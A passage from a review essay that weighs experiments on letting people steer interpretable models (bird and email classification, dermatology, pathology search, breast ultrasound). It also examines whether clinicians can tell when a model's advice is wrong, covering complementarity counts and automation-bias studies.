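The task probably contributed too, because volunteers had to judge the model's original answer and could not submit the new one their edits produced. Even when their edits had brought up the right species, they accepted the original wrong label 35% of the time. The experiment therefore tested whether editing helps people check a model, while the argument for steering is mainly that it helps people correct one.

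### Correcting a sparrow's features

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a larger experiment without most of these problems. Participants named the species themselves, choosing between Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. They worked with a concept bottleneck model that had six concepts, including "striped chest" and "white throat". Clicking a concept switched it on or off and updated the model's answer.

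Given the true concept values, the model classified all 59 test photographs correctly, so the right corrections could always lead to the right answer. This was easier to achieve because the data set gives every bird of a species the same values and the researchers had picked concepts on which the two species differ. They also used only photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible. Steering ought to help under these conditions if it helps anywhere.

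The analysis covered 342 people in four groups. Each person classified ten photographs, and the model was right on exactly eight of them.

| Support | Accuracy | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% |
| Model's label | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but the group that saw only a label did not. The difference between editable concepts and the label alone was not significant (p = 0.637), and even a significant difference could have come from seeing the concepts rather than editing them. The direct test of editing compares the last two rows, which differ by one point (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons).

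All of the improvement came from photographs that the model classified correctly. On those it misclassified, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for unaided people, a figure inferred from the rounded averages. The model's mistakes may therefore have misled some participants even when they could edit the concepts, although this difference was not significant either. The editable group's 83% accuracy nominally counts as complementarity, since the model scored 80%, but so does the 82% of the group with fixed concepts.

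People also left most of the model's errors uncorrected, switching 33% of the concepts it had wrong and 5% of those it had right. They were selective in roughly the right way but made far fewer corrections than the simulated users in earlier experiments. Any estimate of the benefit of steering has to allow for that difference.

One exploratory result does favour editing. When the concepts were fixed, people tended to reject a correct label more often if the list beside it contained visible mistakes, but this tendency disappeared when they could edit the list. That fits the argument that people who can correct one wrong detail need not reject the whole answer. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), and no photograph in the analysis had more than two mistaken concepts.

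### The people who never edited

Of the 86 people who could edit, 30 (35%) never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these 30, the editable group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of the group with only a label (p = 0.049). They conclude that editing helps people who use it.

The obvious alternative explanation is self-selection. People who click on concepts may also look harder at the bird, and the researchers removed the less active third from only one group. Removing them raised that group's average from 83% to 86%, so the people who never edited must have scored about 77%. They had the same information as the group with fixed concepts, which averaged 82%, so they were probably weaker or less careful participants to begin with.

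If the group with fixed concepts contained the same share of such people, and they also scored 77%, the rest of that group would have averaged between 84% and 85%. Editing could then account for a difference of one or two points. Even without this adjustment, the editors' 86% was not significantly higher than the 82% of the whole group with fixed concepts (p = 0.710).

Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but they doubt it explains all of it because of a parallel study in which 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. Accuracy was 76% unaided, 81% with the model's label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. Again, about a third of the people who could edit never did (36%), but excluding them brought no comparable improvement. The researchers argue that if editors were simply better participants, they should have stood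 out in this study too.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the email concepts were vague. They included "operational tone" and "update notification". When two of the researchers labelled the emails independently, they agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the birds. A careful participant can check whether a chest is striped but may still be unsure whether an email has an operational tone. Being careful may therefore have helped participants with the sparrows and not with the emails, whether or not they edited anything.

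The best evidence for editing comes from comparing the same person's answers with and without edits. Among those who edited at least once in the sparrow study, the odds of a right answer were almost three times as high on photographs where they edited as on those where they did not. Differences between diligent and careless people cannot easily explain this. But participants chose when to edit, and they may have done so on photographs where the model's mistake was obvious, which they might have classified correctly anyway. In the email study, accuracy was about the same with edits (82%) as without (83%).

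The emails show that a fixed list of concepts can help people catch the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw the fixed list were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's label (p = 0.047). The sparrow study found no such benefit.

Uneven exclusions are a further, smaller problem for the sparrow study. The researchers dropped 38% of their recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate how much the model helped. To fill the depleted groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results were the same among those 400. The exclusions affected the comparison of fixed with editable concepts least, since only 19 and 9 people in those groups failed the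 checks.

### A fair test of steering

In these experiments, improving the display helped more clearly than letting people edit it. Marking the matching patches added four points on birds, and showing the likely alternatives added ten. Making the display editable added about one point, whether it showed patches or concepts, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. A designer with a limited budget should improve what people see before building controls.

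None of this proves that steering is useless. To detect an improvement from 82% to 85% reliably, an experiment would need about 2,400 decisions per group, and more to account for the same people making repeated decisions. The sparrow study had about 860 per group. Its participants also had only two practice rounds and never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover when a correction was worth making. Someone who used the same model every day might become much better at steering it.

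A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to four versions of the same model:

- fixed concepts;
- concepts that people may edit if they wish;
- concepts that people must confirm or correct one by one, after which the model updates its answer;
- concepts that people must confirm or correct one by one, while the model's answer stays as it was.

Making checking compulsory would remove self-selection, provided the researchers counted everyone they assigned. Participants should name the species themselves, and the model should be wrong about as often as it would be in use. It should make some errors that no edit can fix, since users of a real system would meet those too. The researchers would also need to count the right answers that edits made wrong.

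The most informative comparison would be between two groups who must check every feature, with the model updating its answer in response for only one group, so that only that group can steer it. If both groups scored the same, a paper checklist beside an ordinary model would work as well as a steerable model. If the group with updated answers scored several points higher, that would be the first direct evidence that steering helps.

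## Do the bird-image findings carry over to clinicians?

Few studies have let clinicians steer a model and then measured their diagnoses. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the sparrow experiment. In that study, 12 clinicians with expertise in skin disease, from trainees to consultants, each diagnosed ten photographs showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis.

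The clinicians used a concept bottleneck model with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and moving it made the model recompute its diagnosis. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. The model was right on 88% of its test images but only 70% of the images in the study.

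Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. The changes often made the list of concepts more accurate, but the accuracy of the model's diagnoses mostly stayed the same or fell. Clinicians who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the clinicians base their diagnoses on different concepts. The researchers also classed 45 of the changes as adjustments rather than corrections, meaning that a clinician chose an intermediate value or moved the same slider more than once. Trying out values may teach a clinician how the model behaves, but the model's final diagnosis can then be based on values she doesn't believe are correct.

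With so few participants, the difference of 0.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 12. Bogani and colleagues also point out that the study had no group that worked unaided, saw only the label, or saw concepts it could not edit. So although the clinicians did better than the model's 70%, they might have done just as well without it.

Furby and colleagues see a benefit in how much the clinicians trusted the model. In the 32 readings where clinicians moved a slider, they chose the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, close to the 70% of cases in which it was right. In the other 88 readings, they chose it 82% of the time. But clinicians decided when to move a slider, and they would naturally do so when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with a model about as often as it is right is also not enough, because a clinician can agree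 with it in the cases where it is wrong.

### Pathologists who steered an image search

An earlier experiment at Google was more encouraging, except on accuracy. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search tool called SMILY for pathologists who grade prostate cancer. It does not diagnose anything. A pathologist submits an image of tissue, and the tool returns similar images from past patients with their diagnoses. She can then refine the search in three ways:

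- by region, cropping the image to the part that matters;
- by example, marking useful results to get more like them;
- by concept, moving a slider to see more or less of a feature such as fused glands, which help to separate one cancer grade from the next.

The concept sliders work on numbers that a neural network has already computed. The network represents each image as a list of 128 numbers, q, so that similar images have similar lists. From labelled examples, a simple classifier learns the direction, v, in which the lists change as glands become more fused. About 20 labelled images were enough to learn a direction close to the one learned from all the labels. Moving the slider by an amount s replaces the original query with

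q′ = q + s × v

and the tool returns the images nearest to q′. Before the main experiment, pathologists compared search results without knowing which had used the sliders. The refined results contained more of the chosen concept in 99% of the comparisons.

Twelve pathologists then each assessed three images with SMILY and three with an ordinary search that only listed similar images. On a seven-point scale, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7), the work as less effortful (2.8 against 3.3) and SMILY as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). All 12 preferred SMILY. But neither their diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) nor their certainty (p = 0.7) differed significantly between the two tools. With only 72 diagnoses, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile difference in either direction.

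Cai and colleagues warn that refining a search could encourage confirmation bias. Some pathologists became more confident in a diagnosis as more of the search results shared it. But if a pathologist marks two grade 3 images as good examples, the tool looks for similar images, many of which will probably also be grade 3. She may then mistake the effect of her own choice for new evidence about the patient.

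### Newer tools

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Eight radiologists assessed 300 breast ultrasound cases, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with a model called IBUS. In the second round, the radiologist described each lesion in standard terms, such as its shape and margin. The model combined this description with the image to give a probability of cancer, and the radiologist made the final diagnosis.

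| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists unaided | 67.9% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Model | 84.6% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Radiologists with the model | 74.0% | 83.6% | 78.6% |

The radiologists were more accurate with the model than unaided, and marginally more accurate than the model itself. However, the "model" row also reflects human work, because other radiologists supplied the descriptions the model used. The design also cannot show what caused the radiologists' improvement. They all saw the cases unaided first, and having to describe each lesion systematically may have helped them regardless of the model's answer.

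A side experiment comes closer to testing steering. The eight radiologists reviewed the descriptions the model had used and replaced the terms they considered wrong. Zhong and colleagues then reran the model with each radiologist's version. Its performance rose with some versions and fell with others, and most of the differences were not significant.

Another tool lets clinicians examine a model's predictions but not correct them. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which estimates the risk of death within a year for patients with kidney failure and the risk of preterm birth for pregnant women. Users can trace how a patient's risk has changed and which measurements drive it. Sixteen participants, mostly doctors with some nurses and students, each assessed five cases with AICare and five with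 a plain record. They reported a lower workload and more confidence with AICare, but their accuracy was about the same. The added confidence is not clearly an improvement, since a confident clinician may be less inclined to order another test or ask a colleague.

Physicians can also correct a model between cases. In *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2025), they mark the parts of an image the model should have used, and the system then retrains the model. This could improve diagnoses for later patients, but it doesn't let physicians steer the model during a case.

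Simulated corrections still give much better results than these. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), replacing 18 concepts with their true values raised a model's accuracy by 8.8 points, to 82.8%, while wrong values worsened its performance. The benefit varies by disease. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), perfect corrections raised AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses.

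The "clinician intervention" experiment in *NeRD* (2026) used the data set's labels in place of a clinician's corrections. It made corrections only where the model had misdiagnosed a skin lesion and got at least one concept wrong. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, so about a quarter of the model's wrong diagnoses became right. A clinician would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and would make some mistaken corrections.

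### How a patient differs from a sparrow

Dermatologists know skin lesions far better than the online volunteers knew sparrows, so their corrections should be more accurate. In the dermatology study, the corrected concepts were often more accurate. In the tuberculosis X-ray test, a medical student's input also helped slightly more than an untrained person's. But experts also have less need to steer the model. Bogani and colleagues expect concept models to help most when users are unsure of the answer. A consultant who can see that a concept is wrong often knows the diagnosis as well, and can overrule the model.

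Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from a model but also follow it more readily. In a study of retinal diagnosis, *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions when the model's first choice differed from theirs, compared with 42.6% for experts. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) gave radiologists chest X-ray reports prefilled by a model. Novices gained the most and reached the accuracy of their more experienced colleagues, though assisted readers were still less accurate than the model alone. In the ultrasound study, however, junior and senior radiologists gained about equally (3.6 and 3.3 points).

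Expertise could therefore make steering either more or less useful. Steering should help most when a clinician can describe a finding reliably but can't name the disease, although none of these studies tested such clinicians separately.

Steering also requires the clinician and the model to mean the same thing by a feature's name. The two sparrow researchers agreed on 90% of the concepts, and radiologists seem to agree less. Zhong and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Unaided, the eight radiologists averaged 0.52 on whether a lesion was malignant and only 0.23 on its BI-RADS grade, a standard category of suspicion. Grades combine several features, so agreement on each feature could be higher. But the radiologists also disagreed with some of the original descriptions, and replacing them did not reliably improve the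 model. Such disagreement should make steering less useful in medicine, except for features that clinicians can measure, such as lesion size.

Doctors often know things about a patient that the image does not show. This is a reason to expect steering to help more in medicine than it did with birds, but current tools make little use of that knowledge. The dermatology clinicians received no patient history. The ultrasound radiologists did, but the terms they gave the model described only the lesion's appearance, so they could use the history only when making their own final diagnosis. Doctors' answers might help a model more if the questions covered patient history, as they could in the twenty-questions method, but none of these experiments tested this.

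The true diagnosis is often less certain than a bird's species. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the diagnoses in the ultrasound study, but this leaves out patients who never had tissue taken. Cai and colleagues deliberately chose images on which pathologists had disagreed. Uncertain diagnoses make it harder for clinicians to learn which of their corrections help, and harder for researchers to detect a benefit. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the reference diagnosis is wrong in a share e of cases, independently of the clinicians' own mistakes. A true gain of d then appears as

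measured gain = d × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a real improvement of five points looks like four. Steering may be just as useful as before, but the trial would need more patients to show it.

Time pressure should make steering less useful in high-volume work. With SMILY, the median time for one refinement was 15 seconds by concept and 86 seconds by example. Pathologists usually made several in a row, and the median run took 91 seconds by concept and 139 by example. A run would take several times as long as the 16 to 30 seconds that radiologists in PRAIM typically spent on a mammogram. Steering could still be worthwhile for a difficult biopsy, where the alternative is searching a textbook or asking a colleague.

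### When checking does more harm than good

The other large difference is how often the model is wrong. In the CHM-Corr++ experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the model's answers were wrong, and volunteers who could edit its image patches accepted 86.79% of the right answers and rejected 59.39% of the wrong ones. If they kept these rates with a model that is right in a share p of cases, the share of answers they judged correctly would be

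0.8679 × p + 0.5939 × (1 − p)

Accepting every answer without looking would be correct in a share p of cases. The table compares the two.

| Model is right in | Users judge correctly | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 70% | 79% | 70% |
| 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 99% | 87% | 99% |

A model that is right 95% of the time gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 cases. Users would catch about 30 of them but would also reject about 125 right answers. Checking the answers does better than accepting them all only if the model is right less than about 82% of the time. This break-even point is about 80% with the static explanations from the same experiment, so editing made little difference to it.

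The acceptance and rejection rates probably would not stay fixed, as assumed here, because people who learn that a model is usually right tend to accept more of its answers. Checking helps only if users reject wrong answers more than p / (1 − p) times as often as right ones, where p is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, that threshold is 19. The bird volunteers' ratio was about 4.5. Even users who rejected only 3% of the model's right answers would need to reject more than 57% of its wrong ones.

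Clinicians may tell right answers from wrong ones better than the volunteers did, but the available results don't show a large advantage. Based on the bird rates, users of the 70% accurate model in the dermatology study should be right 79% of the time, and the clinicians were right 78% of the time. For the 78% accurate ultrasound model, the expected figure is 81%, and the radiologists scored 79%. Both tasks had only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. The close match may be luck, since these clinicians also had their own knowledge of the disease.

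*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) shows the same problem with a different kind of model. Clinicians were right in 70.0% of assessments after seeing a correct model answer and in 29.9% after seeing an incorrect one. Their overall accuracy rose from about 50% unaided to about 57% with the model, but accepting its answer every time would have matched the model's own accuracy of 67%.

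The other assumption is that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true in medicine. If the AI were 95% accurate, the bird volunteers, at their measured rates, would reject about 4.2 correct answers for every error they caught. Checking would then be worthwhile if an uncaught error did more than 4.2 times as much harm as a needless rejection. At 99% accuracy, it would have to do more than 22 times as much. If the error is a missed melanoma and the needless rejection leads to a small biopsy, checking may be worthwhile even at 99% accuracy.

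The same reasoning gives a different result for routine screening. If a model misses a cancer in one of every 1,000 mammograms it clears, checking at these rates is worthwhile only if a missed cancer counts for more than about 220 false alarms. High stakes therefore make checking more useful mainly where serious errors are also fairly common.

The dermatology clinicians may already have taken into account that missing a melanoma is more harmful than removing a keratosis. They identified 88% of the melanomas but only 68% of the keratoses, as one would expect from doctors who would rather remove a harmless growth than miss a cancer. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so this caution lowers their score.

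These calculations cover only accepting or rejecting an answer. A clinician who could reach the right diagnosis by correcting a concept would gain more than the bird volunteers did.

### Which findings are likely to transfer

Clinicians, like people classifying bird images, accept many of a model's wrong answers. In the laryngeal study, clinicians were initially right and the model wrong in 102 assessments, and in 24 of these they switched to the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice in only about 65% of the cases where they were initially right.

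Seeing the model's evidence does not always prevent this. Zhong and colleagues describe one malignant lesion for which all the radiologists thought the model had focused on the wrong part of the image. The four junior radiologists had first called the lesion benign, but all four switched to the model's diagnosis, which was correct, even though they rejected the evidence it showed.

Clinicians probably also leave optional controls unused. About a third of the people who could edit concepts in the sparrow and email studies never did so, and neither did five of the 12 dermatology clinicians. In a blackjack experiment by Furby and colleagues, 29 of the 52 lay people who could edit a model's concepts never did. The medical figure comes from very few people, who knew that researchers were watching. Clinicians with patients waiting may use optional controls even less.

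The sizes of the effects do not transfer. The difference of about one point between editable and fixed displays came from experiments in which researchers set how often the model was wrong, and the same controls could have a different effect with another model. The blackjack results weakly suggest this. With a model that chose the right move 81% of the time, players who edited concepts scored 84.3%, and those who didn't scored 75.7%. With a 99% accurate model, the editors scored 83.8% and the others 86.6%. Each version had only 13 players, who decided for themselves whether to edit, so neither difference is reliable. But the pattern fits the break-even calculation, in which people's interventions help less as the model improves.

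Designers also cannot count on steering to increase trust. Pathologists trusted SMILY more than the ordinary search, but in the sparrow and email studies, overall trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Compared with people who saw only the label, those who had edited concepts were less convinced that the model could outperform a novice. They may have become more sceptical because they had seen its mistakes, and this scepticism could be useful if it made them better at recognising wrong answers.

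### A trial that could decide it

Breast ultrasound would suit a clinical trial of steering, because a biopsy eventually settles the diagnosis for many patients. The trial should include patients as they arrive at the clinic, so that the model is wrong as often as in normal use. Researchers should randomise clinicians rather than patients, since a radiologist who has learned how the model responds to corrections would carry that knowledge over to patients in other groups. The trial could use three of the groups proposed for the bird experiment. One group of clinicians would see a fixed list of features. The other two would have to check the same few uncertain features, but the model would update its diagnosis after the checks in only one of them.

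Clinicians in all three groups should be free to overrule the model and should have the same access to the patient's history. A fourth group without the model would show whether any of these arrangements improves on ordinary care. The researchers should also record the model's original diagnosis for every patient, even when the clinician changed it, to measure how well the model would have performed alone.

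Clinicians would need several weeks of practice with feedback before the trial began. The main results should be missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies, reported separately, and the time per patient. Patients who have no biopsy would need at least a year of follow-up, or the trial's count of missed cancers would leave out many that clinicians had wrongly dismissed.

Such a trial would need about 3,200 patients per group to detect an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 92% with 80% power, if every diagnosis were independent. But diagnoses by the same clinician tend to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.02 and each clinician saw 50 patients, each group would need about 6,300 patients and nearly 130 clinicians. Showing a reduction in missed cancers alone could take many more patients.

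A cheaper first step would be to test the same groups on stored cases with a realistic share of model errors. If radiologists' corrections again did not improve the model's diagnoses, as in the ultrasound study, there would be little reason to run the full trial with that model.

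## Can clinicians tell when the model is wrong?

A clinician and a model together outperform the model alone only if the clinician's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. With a strong model, this depends less on how accurate she is alone than on how well she chooses when to overrule it. A doctor who diagnoses 75% of patients correctly alone can still improve on a model that is right 95% of the time if she recognises some of its errors and otherwise accepts its answers. But if a doctor who is right 90% of the time follows her own opinion whenever she and the model disagree, the team will also be right 90% of the time, which is worse than the model alone.

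### Eight ways a case can end

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies each case by whether the clinician's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision were right. It codes these three in order, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which gives eight patterns. In a 101 case, for example, the clinician was right, the model was wrong and the clinician kept her answer.

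They counted these patterns in seven sets of clinical decisions. In all seven, clinicians answered unaided, then saw the model's answer and made a final decision. The table gives the counts for two of the sets.

| Pattern | Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 161 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 16 |
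| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 45 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 5 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 38 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 9 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 4 |

Suppose that clinicians never abandon an answer when the model agrees with it. The team then differs from the model only where a clinician overrules it, so it beats the model exactly when good overrides are more common than bad ones:

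Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Campagner and colleagues call this human correction. Similarly, the team beats the clinician exactly when her switches to the model's answer fix more errors than they cause:

Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Complementarity requires the team to be more accurate than both the clinician alone and the model alone. If the model is more accurate than the clinician, it is enough for the clinician to correct the model's errors, because a team that beats the model also beats the clinician.

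Clinicians do sometimes change an answer that the model has just confirmed. To beat the model, their overrides then have to make up for any harm those changes do:

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001)

The knee data come from 12 radiologists who classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated model. Their overrides were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which put the team 36 decisions behind the model. They also switched to a wrong answer in 11 cases where they and the model had both been right, and corrected only one shared error, so the team finished 46 decisions behind out of 1,548. The model was right in 80% of cases, the team in 77% and the radiologists alone in 76%, so the team achieved augmentation by one percentage point but not complementarity.

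In the spinal data, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures with a real model. They were right in 45 of the 54 cases where they overrode the model and in 38 of the 43 where they switched to its answer. The orthopaedists and model together scored 88%, compared with 79% for the orthopaedists alone and 78% for the model alone. The orthopaedists also changed 26 answers that the model had agreed with, perhaps because they looked again at the image. Those changes left them with six fewer correct decisions overall.

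The spinal result warrants caution because it comes from only 12 images. The published decision counts also don't match the study design. Seven people reading 12 images would make 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288. The knee counts are closer, adding up to 1,548 decisions when 12 people reading 120 scans would make 1,440.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Only three of the seven tasks showed complementarity. The last two columns of the table cover the cases where the clinician and the model disagreed. They show how often clinicians kept a right first answer and how often they kept a wrong one, calculated from the published counts.

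| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Team | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
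| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

When the model disagreed with them, clinicians kept right answers more often than wrong ones in every task, so they could partly tell when the model was wrong. To beat the model, they needed to be better at this when it was right in more of the disagreements. In the bleeding-risk videos, the model was right in 1,025 disagreements and the clinicians in 485, so they had to keep right answers more than 2.1 times as often as wrong ones. They kept them 1.3 times as often. For the clinicians who rated ulcerative colitis, the ratio was only 1.2, but that was enough to beat the model because their initial answers were right in more than half of the disagreements.

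In all four tasks without complementarity, the model was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model makes people less ready to correct it. Their counts better fit the explanation that clinicians overruled the model readily enough, but too often when it was right. In those four tasks, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers, more than in two of the three tasks with complementarity.

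If the knee radiologists had trusted the model more and cut their good and bad overrides by the same proportion, the team would have moved from 77% towards the model's 80% but not past it. To beat the model, they had to choose better when to override it.

### Wrong advice that clinicians followed

The knee radiologists abandoned only 9% of their right answers when the model disagreed. Wrong advice did far more damage in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

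| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of each gap is the help that right suggestions gave. BI-RADS categories are also a matter of judgment. In the breast ultrasound study by Zhong and colleagues, radiologists working unaided agreed on them only a little better than chance. A suggestion could therefore change a radiologist's grade without making her miss a cancer.

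*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, does include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without a model's marks. When the model raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, one unusually cautious person could account for much of the difference, but the direction matches the mammography result.

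In an older experiment, published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to estimate how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to have caused a patient's breathing failure. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician judged two written cases unaided, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

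Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the unaided baseline with the standard model and explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it with the biased model, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The explanations did not prevent the loss, although they revealed the bias. Some showed that the model was responding to low bone density in patients over 80, which is unrelated to why a patient cannot breathe (University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

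Few of those clinicians would have had much experience with such models. Qazi and colleagues therefore tested physicians who had just taken a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, already an older language model by then. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

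*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case with an altered recommendation. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle junction. The altered recommendation was a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

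Physicians with access to flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with access to error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages understate the effect of flawed recommendations, because only half of the recommendations contained errors. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they averaged only about 62% for reasoning on the altered ones. About 30% of the physicians never consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still. The trial shows that errors in the advice reduced accuracy, but because it had no unaided group, it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none.

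Researchers planted the errors in all of these experiments except perhaps the aneurysm study, and made them far more common than a hospital would tolerate. Rare errors could be harder to catch, since a clinician who has seen hundreds of correct answers has less reason to check the next one. A model's natural errors may also often fall on cases that are hard for everyone, while a planted error on an easy case would surprise an expert, who might spot it immediately.

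### Right advice that clinicians ignored

The knee radiologists made the opposite mistake much more often, keeping their wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were first wrong and the model was right. In all of the seven tasks except the colorectal one, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice more often than they gave up a right answer for incorrect advice.

One way to describe both mistakes is by the weight, w, that a clinician gives to the model's evidence:

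odds after advice = odds before advice × (likelihood ratio)^w

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the model is to raise an alarm when the disease is present than when it is absent. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a collapsed lung at 30%, and the model then raises an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 6. If the alarm is new evidence, she should give it a weight of 1, which raises the probability to 72%. A weight of 0.5 would raise it to only 51%, and a weight of 2 would raise it to 94%.

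In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the readings, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the model's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent even though they overlapped.

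Learning to trust the model more would correct the first mistake but make the second worse, because evidence that overlaps with the radiologist's own should get a weight below 1. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case to either the radiologist or the model, rather than to a radiologist with the model's help. Rajpurkar, who took part in the study, later argued for separate roles on similar grounds.

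The effect of AI assistance also varies widely between people, which an average does not show. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that some performed better with the model and others performed worse. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more than stronger ones. The accuracy of the model's prediction mattered much more than these characteristics.

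This can be reconciled with the mammography and aneurysm experiments, in which experience gave some protection, because those experiments measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was sometimes right. An experienced radiologist who is equally resistant to right and wrong advice avoids the model's errors but forgoes its help, so she may end up no better off than a trainee who follows all of it. A hospital therefore cannot rely on seniority alone to decide who should use a model.

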